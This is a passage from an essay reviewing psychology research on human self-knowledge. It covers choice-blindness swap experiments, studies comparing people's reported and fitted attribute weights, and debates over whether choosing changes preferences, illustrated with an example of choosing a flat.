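Most people explained why they preferred a face they had rejected moments earlier. One said, "I chose her because she smiled". Some people mentioned details that were missing from the photograph they had really chosen. In their 2006 article, Johansson and colleagues found that explanations of swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in how uncertain, specific, emotional or complex they were.

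Choice blindness is the failure to report that one's chosen option has been secretly replaced by another. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) write in *'This Is the Person You Selected'* that when such an experiment was described to Johansson's participants, the vast majority were confident they would notice the swaps.

### Jam, morals and pensions

People easily confuse strangers' faces and have little reason to care about them, so researchers have tried swapping other things. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues asked shoppers to taste two jams, then gave them a second taste of what was supposedly their favourite but was actually the jam they had rejected. Most didn't notice, even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

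*Lifting the veil of morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. People rated how far they agreed with a list of statements, and the experimenter then read some of them back and asked for an explanation. Two of these statements had been reversed, so that people who had agreed with a claim appeared to have agreed with its denial. Sixty-nine percent of people accepted at least one of the two reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing them, and people accepted almost a third of reversals even when their original rating was at the end of the scale.

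McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, had 98 people build imaginary pensions out of three to six funds, then explain each portfolio as it was shown on a screen. In two of the five rounds, the experimenters replaced one of the funds, first with a similar fund and later with one with a very different level of risk. People caught 24.5% of the first swaps and 33.8% of the second. The experiment ended for each person once they noticed a swap, so the 24 people who caught the first never faced the second. If all 24 would have caught the second swap too, its detection rate rises to 50% and the overall rate rises from 28.5% to 37.2%.

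People are much better at noticing a swap with some other choices. Sagana and her colleagues showed 34 people films of minor crimes and asked which character in each was the most sympathetic. Most chose a victim or a bystander, so they could easily tell when the photograph they got back showed someone with a different role.

| What people chose | Swaps reported at the time | Including reports afterwards |
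|---|---|---|
| The more attractive face | 13% | At most 26% |
| Ratings of moral principles | About a third | About 40% |
| Ratings of current moral issues | Nearly half | Hardly any more |
| Pension funds | About 25% | 28.5% to 37.2% |
| The most sympathetic film character | 74% | 79% |

People notice swaps even more often when the options are familiar. In *Can chocolate cure blindness?* (2016), Somerville and McGowan found that children choosing between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85% of swaps. The 13% from the first experiment is therefore not a measure of how well people keep track of their choices in general.

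People who miss a swap also don't always make up a reason for the choice. McLaughlin and Somerville classified 115 explanations from people who had missed one. In 62% of them, people were still describing the fund they had originally chosen, although a different one was on the screen. Only 20% contained details that clearly belonged to the new fund or contradicted the old one, and the rest were too vague to classify or gave no reason at all. Clear confabulation therefore occurred in 23 of 168 swaps, or about 14%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the raters were told to be cautious in doubtful cases.

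### Noticing and keeping quiet

Some people may notice a swap and say nothing because they don't want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake or they assume they pressed the wrong key. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The researchers swapped eight of their choices. The photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds before people had to explain their choice, while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers told people about the swaps and asked them to pick them out from a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

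People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time, but later identified 115 of the 138 they hadn't mentioned. Ten people mentioned none at the time. Nine of them later explained that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for whatever was on the screen. If they knew they hadn't chosen that option, they weren't confabulating, because people who confabulate believe their own explanations.

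Silence seems to explain less when the photographs are black-and-white faces, like those in many earlier experiments. In a second experiment, 23 people picked out only 20 of the 68 swapped faces they had let pass. But this test also missed many swaps that people had certainly noticed, since they picked out only 53% of the ones they had mentioned aloud. And they wrongly picked out 9% of the pairs that came back unswapped. If c is the share of the unmentioned swaps that people had noticed, the share they pick out should be about

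0.53c + 0.09(1 - c)

Setting this equal to 20/68 gives a c of just under a half. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives 96%.

Both estimates could be too high, because people might pass the memory test without having noticed anything at the time. Someone might remember explaining a photograph of a beach, see that she much prefers the forest next to it, and work out that the researchers must have swapped them. People's pupils widened more for swapped photographs than for real choices, even when they said nothing. This is only weak evidence that they noticed, because pupils also widen with mental effort and can't show whether a person knew what was wrong. Stronger evidence is that 30 of the 41 people in the first experiment brought up the swaps when the researchers asked if they had noticed anything special, before anyone had told them.

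Two other studies suggest that many unreported swaps really do go unnoticed. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people who were told to look out for swaps still accepted some options they had rejected, though they had no obvious reason to keep quiet about a swap they noticed. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, made it easy to object by including a button marked "I chose the other card" among the possible reasons for each choice. In their first experiment, 77 students still caught only about one swap in five.

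Marchant and colleagues also varied how competent the experimenter seemed. After the first of three swaps, a fake Windows error interrupted the task for two groups of students, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident with one group and incompetent with the other. Similarly few students in each group had caught the first swap, but 11% caught the second with the competent researcher, compared with 44% with the incompetent one. By the last swap, the difference had shrunk and was no longer reliable. In two further experiments, people who had heard or read something unflattering about the researchers beforehand were also better at catching the first swap, but not the later ones.

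One explanation is that people compare how likely they are to have made a mistake with how likely the experimenter is to have made one. Suppose someone gets back a face that she doesn't remember choosing. She thinks there is a 5% chance that she would misremember or click on the wrong face, and a 0.1% chance that the experimenter would mix up the photographs. She should conclude, by odds of 50 to 1, that the mistake was hers. If the experimenter seems incompetent and she puts the chance of a mix-up at 5%, the two explanations become equally likely. On this account, accepting a swap can be sensible. But people with low expectations of the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that hadn't happened, at least in the second and third experiments, so some of them may just have become more willing to complain.

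### Does guided description give access to the process?

People catch far more swaps if someone helps them describe their choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment but had an expert guide people in describing some of their choices. With this help, people caught the swap in 80% of cases. Marchant and colleagues give the rate without help as 33%.

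Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but they conclude that people can access the process through "specific mental acts". The impressive jump in detection doesn't establish this, because to catch a swap, someone only has to know which face she chose. Describing a choice with an expert's help probably makes her remember the face better, whether or not she learns why she liked it. The extra attention may also make her more willing to object.

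A control group could help separate these explanations. An expert would guide this group through describing the two faces without asking how they decided. If they caught just as many swaps, better memory of the options would be enough to explain the result. To show that guidance gives people access to the causes of their choices, researchers would have to influence the choice in a measurable way, such as by changing the order of the photographs, and test whether guided people report that influence more accurately. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence that people can keep track of what they chose than that they can observe why they chose it.

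### Forgetting, not knowing why, and changing one's mind

Suppose Nora chooses flat A, but the letting agent hands her the keys to flat B and says it is the one she picked. She thanks him and tells a friend that she wanted to be near her work. She may have forgotten that she chose A. She may have briefly remembered choosing A but never known why, and so found it easy to come up with reasons for B. Or she may have come to prefer B when the agent told her it was her choice.

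Forgetting matters when there is a delay. In other experiments by Sagana and colleagues, people tried to pick out the characters from a film in a set of photographs. They failed to object to about a third of swaps when they were shown the swapped photograph immediately, but to 68% when they were shown it 48 hours later. Forgetting is a less obvious explanation when the swap happens within seconds, although people may never have formed a clear memory of a face they saw only briefly. McLaughlin and Somerville found that people who remembered more about the pension task were not significantly better at catching swaps, but the memory test had only five questions.

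Swaps don't directly test whether people know why they chose something, which is a separate question. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment knew which pair they had chosen, even if they were wrong about the reason. Conversely, Nora could fail to notice that she has the wrong keys and still be right that light drew her to A.

Philosophers disagree about the third possibility. According to the choice-error reading, Nora still prefers A, so she is wrong about her own preference when she defends B. According to the choice-change reading, she now prefers B and is wrong only in thinking that she preferred it all along. The philosopher Dominic Lopes suggested in 2014 that people shown the swapped faces came to prefer the face in front of them because they believed they had chosen it.

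Choice change has some support. People's later choices and ratings tend to favour the option they wrongly accepted, which would be odd if they had only misspoken. We also don't normally say people are misreporting what they like just because they liked something else earlier. And if Nora only slightly preferred A, her preference wouldn't have to change much for her to favour B. In the random utility model, someone who picks A 60% of the time would pick B the other 40% even without a swap. One participant in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* called the choice "a 50:50 decision", which suggests that some people knowingly accept a swap because they don't much mind which option they get.

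But later choices aren't conclusive, because someone who believes she chose B before may choose it again to be consistent. Choice change also fits badly with the people who went on praising their original pension fund, who seem to have kept their preference and overlooked the swap. People probably miss swaps for different reasons, with choice change most likely where the original preference was weak. But even choice change can't make every part of their explanations true. For example, "I chose her because she smiled" is a false claim about the past, whatever the speaker prefers now.

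People who object to an outcome can also be wrong about their own choice. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. So people seem to work out what they chose partly from what they remember doing.

### From swapped choices to real ones

If people explain swapped and real choices in much the same way, they may make up their reasons for real choices too. Vogel (2024) defends a similar view in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a thesis supervised by Johansson and Hall. Brain scans showed that when people explained choices they hadn't made, they used a network of regions that also helps people understand others. Vogel takes this as evidence that people mostly know themselves by interpreting their own behaviour.

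This inference is flawed because people can't remember reasons for choosing a face they rejected. If they sincerely try to explain the choice, they have to interpret it. When they explain a real choice, they may have a memory to draw on, so their explanation may be accurate even if it looks just like an explanation of a swapped choice. The pension study suggests that such memories exist, because most people who missed a swap described the attractions of a fund that was no longer on the screen. They may still have been wrong about whether those attractions decided their choice.

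The experiments undermine the common tendency to trust a reason more if it is detailed and comes without hesitation, because people can give such reasons for choosing something they turned down a few seconds ago. When Nora says the light decided it, her friend can't tell from her confidence whether she is remembering the viewing or working out why someone like her would want flat A.

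## How accurately do people report what they weighed?

Nora's friend doesn't have to go by how confident she sounds. If she has chosen between enough flats, he can estimate from her choices how much light counts with her, and check what she says against that. Psychologists have tested self-knowledge this way since the 1960s. The method has five steps:

1. Describe each flat by a few attributes, and vary these independently of each other.
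2. Have Nora choose between many pairs of flats.
3. Find the attribute weights that best reproduce her choices (her fitted weights).
4. Ask her how much each attribute counted while she was choosing (her reported weights).
5. Compare the two.

The first step matters because if every bright flat were also close to Nora's work, nobody could tell from her choices whether she wanted light or a short commute.

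### An example with three attributes

Suppose every flat has a score out of 10 for light, cheapness and closeness to work. The fitted weights come from the trade-offs Nora makes. If she is equally likely to choose a flat that is 1 point brighter or one that is 2 points cheaper, a point of light is worth 2 points of cheapness to her. If it also takes 6 points of closeness to make up for 1 point of light, her weights are 60% for light, 30% for cheapness and 10% for closeness. Exact ties like these are rare, so a computer searches for the weights that make all her choices together most probable under the random utility model.

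Afterwards she reports her own weights:

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 45% |
| Cheapness | 30% | 35% |
| Closeness to work | 10% | 20% |

She has the order right, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.97. But she understates light by 15 points and overstates closeness by 10. The correlation can be high despite these errors because it measures whether the weights rise and fall together, not whether the numbers match.

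Such errors could lead a letting agent to recommend the wrong flat to Nora. A bright flat might score 9 for light, 4 for cheapness and 3 for closeness, and a darker one 5, 7 and 8. With her fitted weights, the bright flat wins by 6.9 to 5.9, but with her reported weights, the darker one wins by 6.3 to 6.05.

### Why early studies may have been too harsh

Nora's errors follow a pattern that Slovic and Lichtenstein described in a 1971 review. People tended to overstate the weight they gave minor attributes and understate their reliance on one or two major ones. Cash and Oppenheimer explain in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024) that the studies of that period used linear regression to estimate people's real weights, then compared them with the weights people stated.

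People may have struggled partly because they had to put numbers on their weights. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that many people could recognise their own fitted weights in a line-up that included other people's. This is an easier test, though. If Nora is the only person in the line-up who puts more than half her weight on light, she can pick out her own set without knowing anything about her other weights.

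How researchers compared the two sets of weights also caused problems. Harte and Koele (1995), in *A Comparison of Different Methods for the Elicitation of Attribute Weights*, had people judge many fictitious persons. They estimated each judge's weights by fitting a statistical model, analysing what the judge said while thinking aloud, and asking directly. They found correlations unsuitable for comparing the results, because correlations were unstable with so few attributes and too low when a judge's weights were nearly equal. For example, if a judge's fitted weights were 34%, 33% and 33%, and the reported weights were 33%, 34% and 33%, the correlation would be -0.5, although no reported weight was off by more than one percentage point.

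So Harte and Koele used each set of weights to predict the judgements, and all three did about equally well. They concluded that the three methods give similar results. But this test may be too lenient, since quite different weights often lead to the same judgement. Nora's reported weights, even if inaccurate, would pass whenever one flat was clearly better overall.

The early studies also assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that this probably gave a false picture of people's self-knowledge, because many people use shortcuts. Suppose Nora cares only about light and cheapness, and counts how many of the two each flat wins on, ignoring the size of the difference. If the flats in each pair differ by 6 points in light but only 2 in cheapness,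 a flat that wins on light will tie with one that wins on cheapness. A researcher who fits a model that adds up points can explain these ties only by making a point of cheapness worth 3 points of light, which gives weights of 25% for light and 75% for cheapness. If Nora truthfully says she cared about both equally, the researcher will conclude that she doesn't know how much each mattered to her.

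### A hundred choices between homes

To avoid this mistake, Morris and colleagues tested which rule best fitted each person's choices. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three experiments. In the first two, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third experiment used real films, with attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and people had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before each choice, to discourage them from clicking through.

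The researchers considered three shortcuts:

- deciding on one attribute alone
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much

People can use full weighing, any one of the three shortcuts, or the third shortcut combined with either of the others, which makes six possible methods. Full weighing best fitted the choices of only 40% of people. To check that the analysis could tell the methods apart, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of them.

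After choosing, people read a description of each shortcut and said how well it described what they had done. They also said how much they had cared about each attribute.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between fitted and reported weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
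| The same, for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Correctly reported the whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row of correlations matters because about half the people choosing homes used only one attribute. They could get a perfect correlation by naming it, and most did. Leaving these people out lowers the average correlations only slightly. The correlations also stayed high when the researchers dropped any attribute to which a person gave almost no weight, so people were reporting more than which attributes they had ignored. On a scale from -1 to 1, the reported weights differed from the fitted ones by an average of about 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

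Morris and colleagues don't explain why people did worse with films. Fewer people relied on a single attribute (15%), but this can't be the whole reason, because a large gap remains when people who did so are excluded. Films with good plots may also tend to have good dialogue, which would make it harder to separate the two weights in the model. Some of the apparent errors would then come from the model rather than from people's reports. The same could happen whenever the model doesn't match how someone chooses, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds on accuracy.

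The reports about method are less impressive. Across the three experiments, 35% to 47% of people correctly reported which of the six methods they had used. That is better than the one in six expected from random guessing, but about 40% would have been right if everyone had given the most respectable answer, that they weighed everything up, because 40% really did. Better evidence of self-knowledge is that people who used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who didn't, a difference that wouldn't exist if everyone had given the same answer.

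### What observers and experts got wrong

Morris and colleagues tested whether outsiders could describe the choices as well as the choosers themselves. Each of 421 new people watched all 100 choices made by one person in the homes or films experiment, clicked on the same options, and then answered the same questions about that person. The observers earned more money for more accurate answers, but the original choosers did not.

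The observers still did worse. For homes, their reports correlated with the chooser's fitted weights at about 0.63 on average, compared with 0.80 for the choosers' own reports. For films, the figures were about 0.32 and 0.57. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the whole method correctly. Nisbett and Bellows's observers had much less information, since they never saw a file.

The choosers must have known something that wasn't visible in their choices. Morris and colleagues think they probably introspected, but also consider that people might remember choosing real homes or have theories about themselves, such as "I'm the kind of person who hates a small home". If so, people with more experience of renting should have been more accurate, and they weren't. Observers should also have done better when they were similar to the chooser in characteristics such as age, but similarity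 made almost no difference.

These checks don't rule out the simpler explanation that people already knew their tastes before the experiment. Someone who has always wanted a big kitchen can choose accordingly and say so afterwards, without observing how she chose. Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know what they like, so they could accept that she has this advantage over an observer. Knowing their tastes would also explain why people reported their weights better than their method. Knowing that you like big kitchens helps you say how much the kitchen mattered, but not whether you compared the sizes of the differences or just counted how many features favored each option. However, the choosers were also slightly better than observers at reporting the method, which is harder to explain by their knowledge of their own tastes.

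This accuracy surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, nobody predicted more, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. Yet the whole group predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report the whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

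### Fourteen choices instead of a hundred

Cash and Oppenheimer worry that making 100 similar choices in a row, as in the older studies, may push people towards simple rules, which are easy to remember and report. Their own method, Knowledge of Weights, needs far fewer choices. In their first study, 239 people imagined buying a house and made 14 choices, each between three houses described by six attributes, including commuting time, size and mortgage cost. They then divided 100% between the attributes according to how much each had counted, and repeated the task a day or two later with different houses.

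Fourteen choices are too few to estimate one person's weights from scratch, so the model also uses information from the rest of the sample. It estimates how much each person likes each level of each attribute, and then calculates the weight of an attribute as

weight = 100 × (utility of best level - utility of worst level) / sum of these differences over all attributes

If the differences for Nora are 3 for light, 1.5 for cheapness and 0.5 for closeness, her weights are again 60%, 30% and 10%. These weights depend on which flats are on offer. If the researcher left out the darkest flats, so that the difference for light fell from 3 to 1, its weight would fall to 33%, although Nora liked light as much as ever. If she then reported how much she cares about light in general, she would seem to be wrong.

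The correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.54 on the first occasion and 0.53 on the second. These figures are much lower than the 0.80 and 0.86 for homes in the other experiments, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the nine attributes, which shows whether people know which attributes count most for them. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across people, which shows whether those who say the mortgage matters more to them than to others are right. If everyone gave the mortgage the most weight and the garden the least, and said so, they would all do well on the first measure, but the second could still be zero if they had no idea how they differed from each other.

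Noise also lowers the correlation. Stated weights had a test-retest reliability of 0.76 over the two occasions, but fitted weights only 0.47. With those reliabilities, the attenuation formula predicts a correlation of only about 0.60 even for perfect self-knowledge, and it corrects the observed 0.54 to about 0.90. The corrected figure is probably too high. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that fitted weights would have had a reliability of 0.75 if people had applied the same preferences on both occasions. If people's weights really changed overnight, 0.75 is the right reliability to use, and the corrected correlation is about 0.72.

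We can avoid correlations altogether by asking how well people's stated weights predict their choices. On the same day, stated weights predicted about 83% of choices, compared with 93% for the fitted weights and 33% for guessing. But the fitted weights had an unfair advantage, because the model had already seen those choices. When each set of weights had to predict choices from the other occasion, the fitted weights were right about 83% of the time and the stated weights about 81%. So to predict what these people would choose tomorrow, it was nearly as good to ask them what mattered as to analyse 14 of their choices. (The stated weights did have some help, since the researchers took each person's ranking of the levels within an attribute from the fitted model.)

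A second study, with 825 people, covered houses, jobs, colleges and romantic partners. The average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51 in all four. Cash and Oppenheimer also simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, and even their correlations were only 0.59 to 0.65. But the simulated people's stated and fitted weights implied different choices in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 14% to 17% for real people and about two-thirds for people choosing at random. Real people therefore have good but incomplete knowledge of their weights.

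The correlation was lower for songs, at 0.39. In this study, 220 people chose between songs based on descriptions of features such as tempo and how easy the songs were to dance to, and later listened to three of the songs. Those who knew better how they weighed these features weren't significantly more likely to have chosen the song they enjoyed most. When they chose wrongly, though, they tended to miss out on slightly less enjoyment.

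One recent result is much less favourable. In an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and also rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that counted most in their choices, and about 11% would have done so by chance. Perhaps people know less about how they choose food. But nine separate weights are hard to estimate from 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed they needed that many. More than half of Farber's participants also showed no systematic strategy, so many of them may have had no clear top attribute to report.

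### Who knows their own weights?

Accuracy varies widely around the average. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, some people described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. The researchers tested whether traits such as reasoning ability, control of attention, experience with the kind of choice and how insightful people considered themselves predicted accuracy, and none did so reliably. Cash and Oppenheimer mention a similar finding from their work on school choice, that parents of high-school children knew no more about their own weights than other people did.

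Some of the variation is probably noise, because a correlation over nine attributes is a rough measure of one person's self-knowledge. But it can't all be noise, because when Cash and Oppenheimer scored the distance between each person's stated and fitted weights, the scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.59. Some people seem to know their weights better than others, at least from one day to the next, and researchers don't yet know why.

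This makes it hard to know whose account to trust. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants rated their confidence in their stated weights at about 80 out of 100 in every domain, including songs, where the weights were least accurate. If Nora says she is thoughtful and knows what she wants, her friend learns little about whether she is right.

### Can people learn to notice more?

Morris and colleagues suggest that people may have differed in how much attention they paid to their own thinking as they chose. Many therapists assume that patients can learn this kind of attention and use it to understand why they make bad decisions. In a 2023 paper, Adam Morris had compared the influences people miss to the gorilla in a famous experiment, in which people counting basketball passes fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. On this view, people are able to notice these influences,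 and training could help them do so.

Morris and colleagues propose this for future experiments but did not test it. Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Cash and Oppenheimer's participants were no more accurate the second time. But they got no instruction or feedback in between, and had only a day or two to improve. The guided interviews that helped people catch swapped photographs come closer to training, but they tested whether people remembered which face they had chosen, not whether they knew why they had chosen it.

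A good test of training would have to distinguish better perception from greater suspicion. Suppose a researcher changes the order of the options and finds that 10% of the people it influenced report an influence, along with 5% of those it didn't. After training, the figures rise to 50% and 45%. More people now report the real influence, but they are hardly better at telling whether it affected them, because nearly the same share of uninfluenced people report one too. To show better perception, training would need to widen the gap between the two groups. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were already prone to reporting influences that weren't there, as when they wrongly said that a noisy power saw had lowered their film ratings.

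### Why the shoppers did so much worse

The people choosing homes reported fairly accurately what they had weighed, while Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not realize that position affected which stockings they took. Both results can be right because the researchers asked about different things. The home choosers had to say how much they had used visible, labeled attributes that anyone would accept as reasons. The shoppers would have had to detect an influence they had never thought of as a reason.

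A person can accurately report how much weight she gives each attribute and still not notice something else that affects her choices. Suppose that when Nora compares two flats, the one she saw last gets an extra 0.5 units of utility. If the flats are otherwise tied, she will choose the last one 62% of the time. If a researcher shows the flats in random order, the extra utility will go to bright flats as often as dark ones, so her fitted weights will stay in about the same proportions. She could report those weights perfectly and still sincerely deny that the order made any difference.

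The experiments with homes and films couldn't test whether people know that they favour the option on one side. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the options and excluded people who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. Both are sensible ways to get clean estimates of the weights, but a weaker habit of choosing one side would have counted as noise, and participants didn't have to report it.

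Their experiments also made accurate reporting easier. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, although not that they would have to describe it later. The table also listed every attribute, while people were choosing and when they reported their weights. People choosing a flat don't get such a list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people who listed their own objectives for an important decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as the rest. Nora might say that she considered only light, rent and distance, then remember the noisy pub next to flat B when her friend mentions it. People may also have reasons not to notice or admit some influences, such as an applicant's race when they are hiring.

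Weights also describe a pattern over many choices, while Nora's claim that the light decided it is about a single choice. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, light matters most to her, but it won't decide every choice. If one flat is 1 point brighter and 3 points cheaper than another, and equally close to work, she would prefer the first even if the two were equally bright. She could know her weights exactly and still overstate how much light affected this choice, because it usually matters most.

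Even so, the newer experiments count against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people generally explain their choices no better than an outsider would, but not against the claim that people miss influences they never considered. Morris and colleagues suggest testing the second claim with their own method, by adding subtle visual cues that change how people choose and seeing whether people can report the change. If they can, it would be much harder to explain their accuracy as just knowing what they like. Until someone tries this, Nora's friend has good reason to believe her when she says she cares more about light than about a short walk to work, but much less reason to believe her when she says the order of the viewings didn't affect her choice.

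## Does choosing, or giving reasons, change what people want?

Choosing probably does change what people want, but by less than psychologists believed for fifty years. Asking people for their reasons may change it too, although the best-known evidence comes from small experiments. Both effects complicate the study of self-knowledge, because a researcher who asks someone to choose a flat and explain the choice may alter the preference the study is meant to measure.

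### Rating, choosing and rating again

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard test, the free-choice experiment, in 1956. People rate a set of items, such as posters or records, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives.

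The usual explanation for this has been cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions don't fit together (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). Someone who turns down a poster she likes for another has given up the first one's good points and accepted the second one's faults, and she can feel better about this by changing her opinion of both. A rival explanation, self-perception, involves no discomfort. If she isn't sure which poster she likes more, she may infer from her choice that she prefers the one she took.

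Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings of the chosen and rejected options would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone rates two posters 5 out of 10, but her true liking is 6 for one and 4 for the other. When she chooses, she will probably take the one she likes more. If she then rates both accurately, the chosen poster will rise to 6 and the rejected one will fall to 4. The experimenter records a spread of 2 points, although her liking for each poster hasn't changed.

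She may sometimes choose the wrong poster, which would give a spread of -2. In the random utility model, a lead of 2 units means that she picks the better-liked poster about 88% of the time. If a point of liking is worth one unit, the average spread is

0.88 × 2 - 0.12 × 2 = 1.5 points

The spread disappears only if her first ratings are perfect or her choices have nothing to do with what she likes.

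The artefact also reproduces the finer predictions of dissonance theory. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. Hard choices produced a clear spread and easy ones hardly any, as the theory predicts. When both items had high ratings, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both had low ratings, it came from a rise in the chosen item's. This happens because very high ratings are often a little too high. If two posters are both rated 9 but are truly worth 9 and 7, the chosen one stays near 9 when rated again and the rejected one drops towards 7.

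Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). Children who had picked sticker A over sticker B then chose between B and a third sticker, C. All three stickers had been rated equally. The children took B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had been given A without choosing it. Rejecting B may have made them like it less, but they could also have chosen this way without any change in preference. A child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and two of those three orders put C above B. If the orders were equally common to begin with, children with fixed preferences would take B only a third of the time.

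Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof of their argument. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, though they partly recovered the result. But Chen and Risen's objection doesn't depend on the proof, because they also produced the artefact in an experiment.

### What is left without the artefact

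In that experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some chose between the two rankings and the others chose after both. A choice made at the end can't affect earlier rankings, but the two prints still moved apart in the second group. Any effect of choosing must therefore appear as a larger spread in the first group. Izuma and Murayama report that Chen and Risen found no such difference at first, then found one that narrowly missed statistical significance when they repeated the experiment with a choice that mattered more to people.

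Another solution is to use a choice that reveals nothing about the person. Sharot and colleagues (2010) told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick one anyway. The screen actually showed a nonsense string of letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, but not to destinations a computer had picked for them.

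Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the artefact properly and found an average effect of d = 0.26, where d is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation. An earlier analysis of traditional experiments had found 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.49 and no sign that journals had favoured positive results. If the newer estimate is right, perhaps a third of the traditional effect was artefact. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that a person who has chosen will show more spread than a person who hasn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

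Some careful tests find no effect of choosing on preferences. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that asked people to compare the items and found no evidence that choosing changed their preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran a large online experiment with lotteries for real money, and registered their plans beforehand. People first chose between lottery A and another lottery, which was assigned at random to be plainly better or plainly worse. Nearly everyone should reject A for the better lottery and take it over the worse one, so this choice doesn't reveal their tastes. They then chose between A and a new lottery, B, where each had some advantage. If people come to like what they choose, those who had taken A the first time should have chosen it over B more often than those who had rejected it. The two groups chose A almost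 exactly as often.

This is good evidence that choosing doesn't by itself change people's preferences between lotteries. But someone who chooses option a because the alternative is plainly worse has no regrets to reduce and no reason to infer that she likes a. Nora's choice between a bright flat and a convenient one is much closer to Brehm's experiment, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic leave open whether that kind of choice has an effect.

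### After an unnoticed swap

Secretly swapping people's choices also avoids the artefact, because the experimenter decides at random which choices to swap. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose one face from each of 15 pairs, and swapped three of each person's choices. People explained why they had chosen the face in their hand, and they rated both faces. Later they chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps, and rated every face on its own.

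People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time if they had received the one they picked, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had originally rejected more than half the time. The 43.8% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they hardly care which face they get, and they would then have been less consistent anyway. Comparing 93.3% with 56.6% avoids this problem because the 56.6% includes the swaps people noticed.

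The ratings shifted too. When there had been no swap, people at the end of the session rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one on a ten-point scale. After a swap, the gap was only 0.2 points, mostly because they rated the rejected face higher.

Johansson and colleagues tested whether people grew fonder of a face just because they had looked at it for longer. They gave another group the faces its members had rejected and let them look for ten seconds, without pretending that these were the ones they had chosen. This group stuck with their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people in the same experiment who had explained a swapped choice. So believing that they had chosen the face, or explaining why, seems to have changed people's preferences more than looking at it did. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because everyone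 who received a swapped face also had to explain it.

Johansson and colleagues prefer self-perception to dissonance as an explanation, partly because in an earlier study people's pupils showed no sign of surprise when they missed a swap. The 2025 experiment with colour photographs weakens that argument, because pupils widened at swaps that people failed to mention, and many of those people later said they had noticed.

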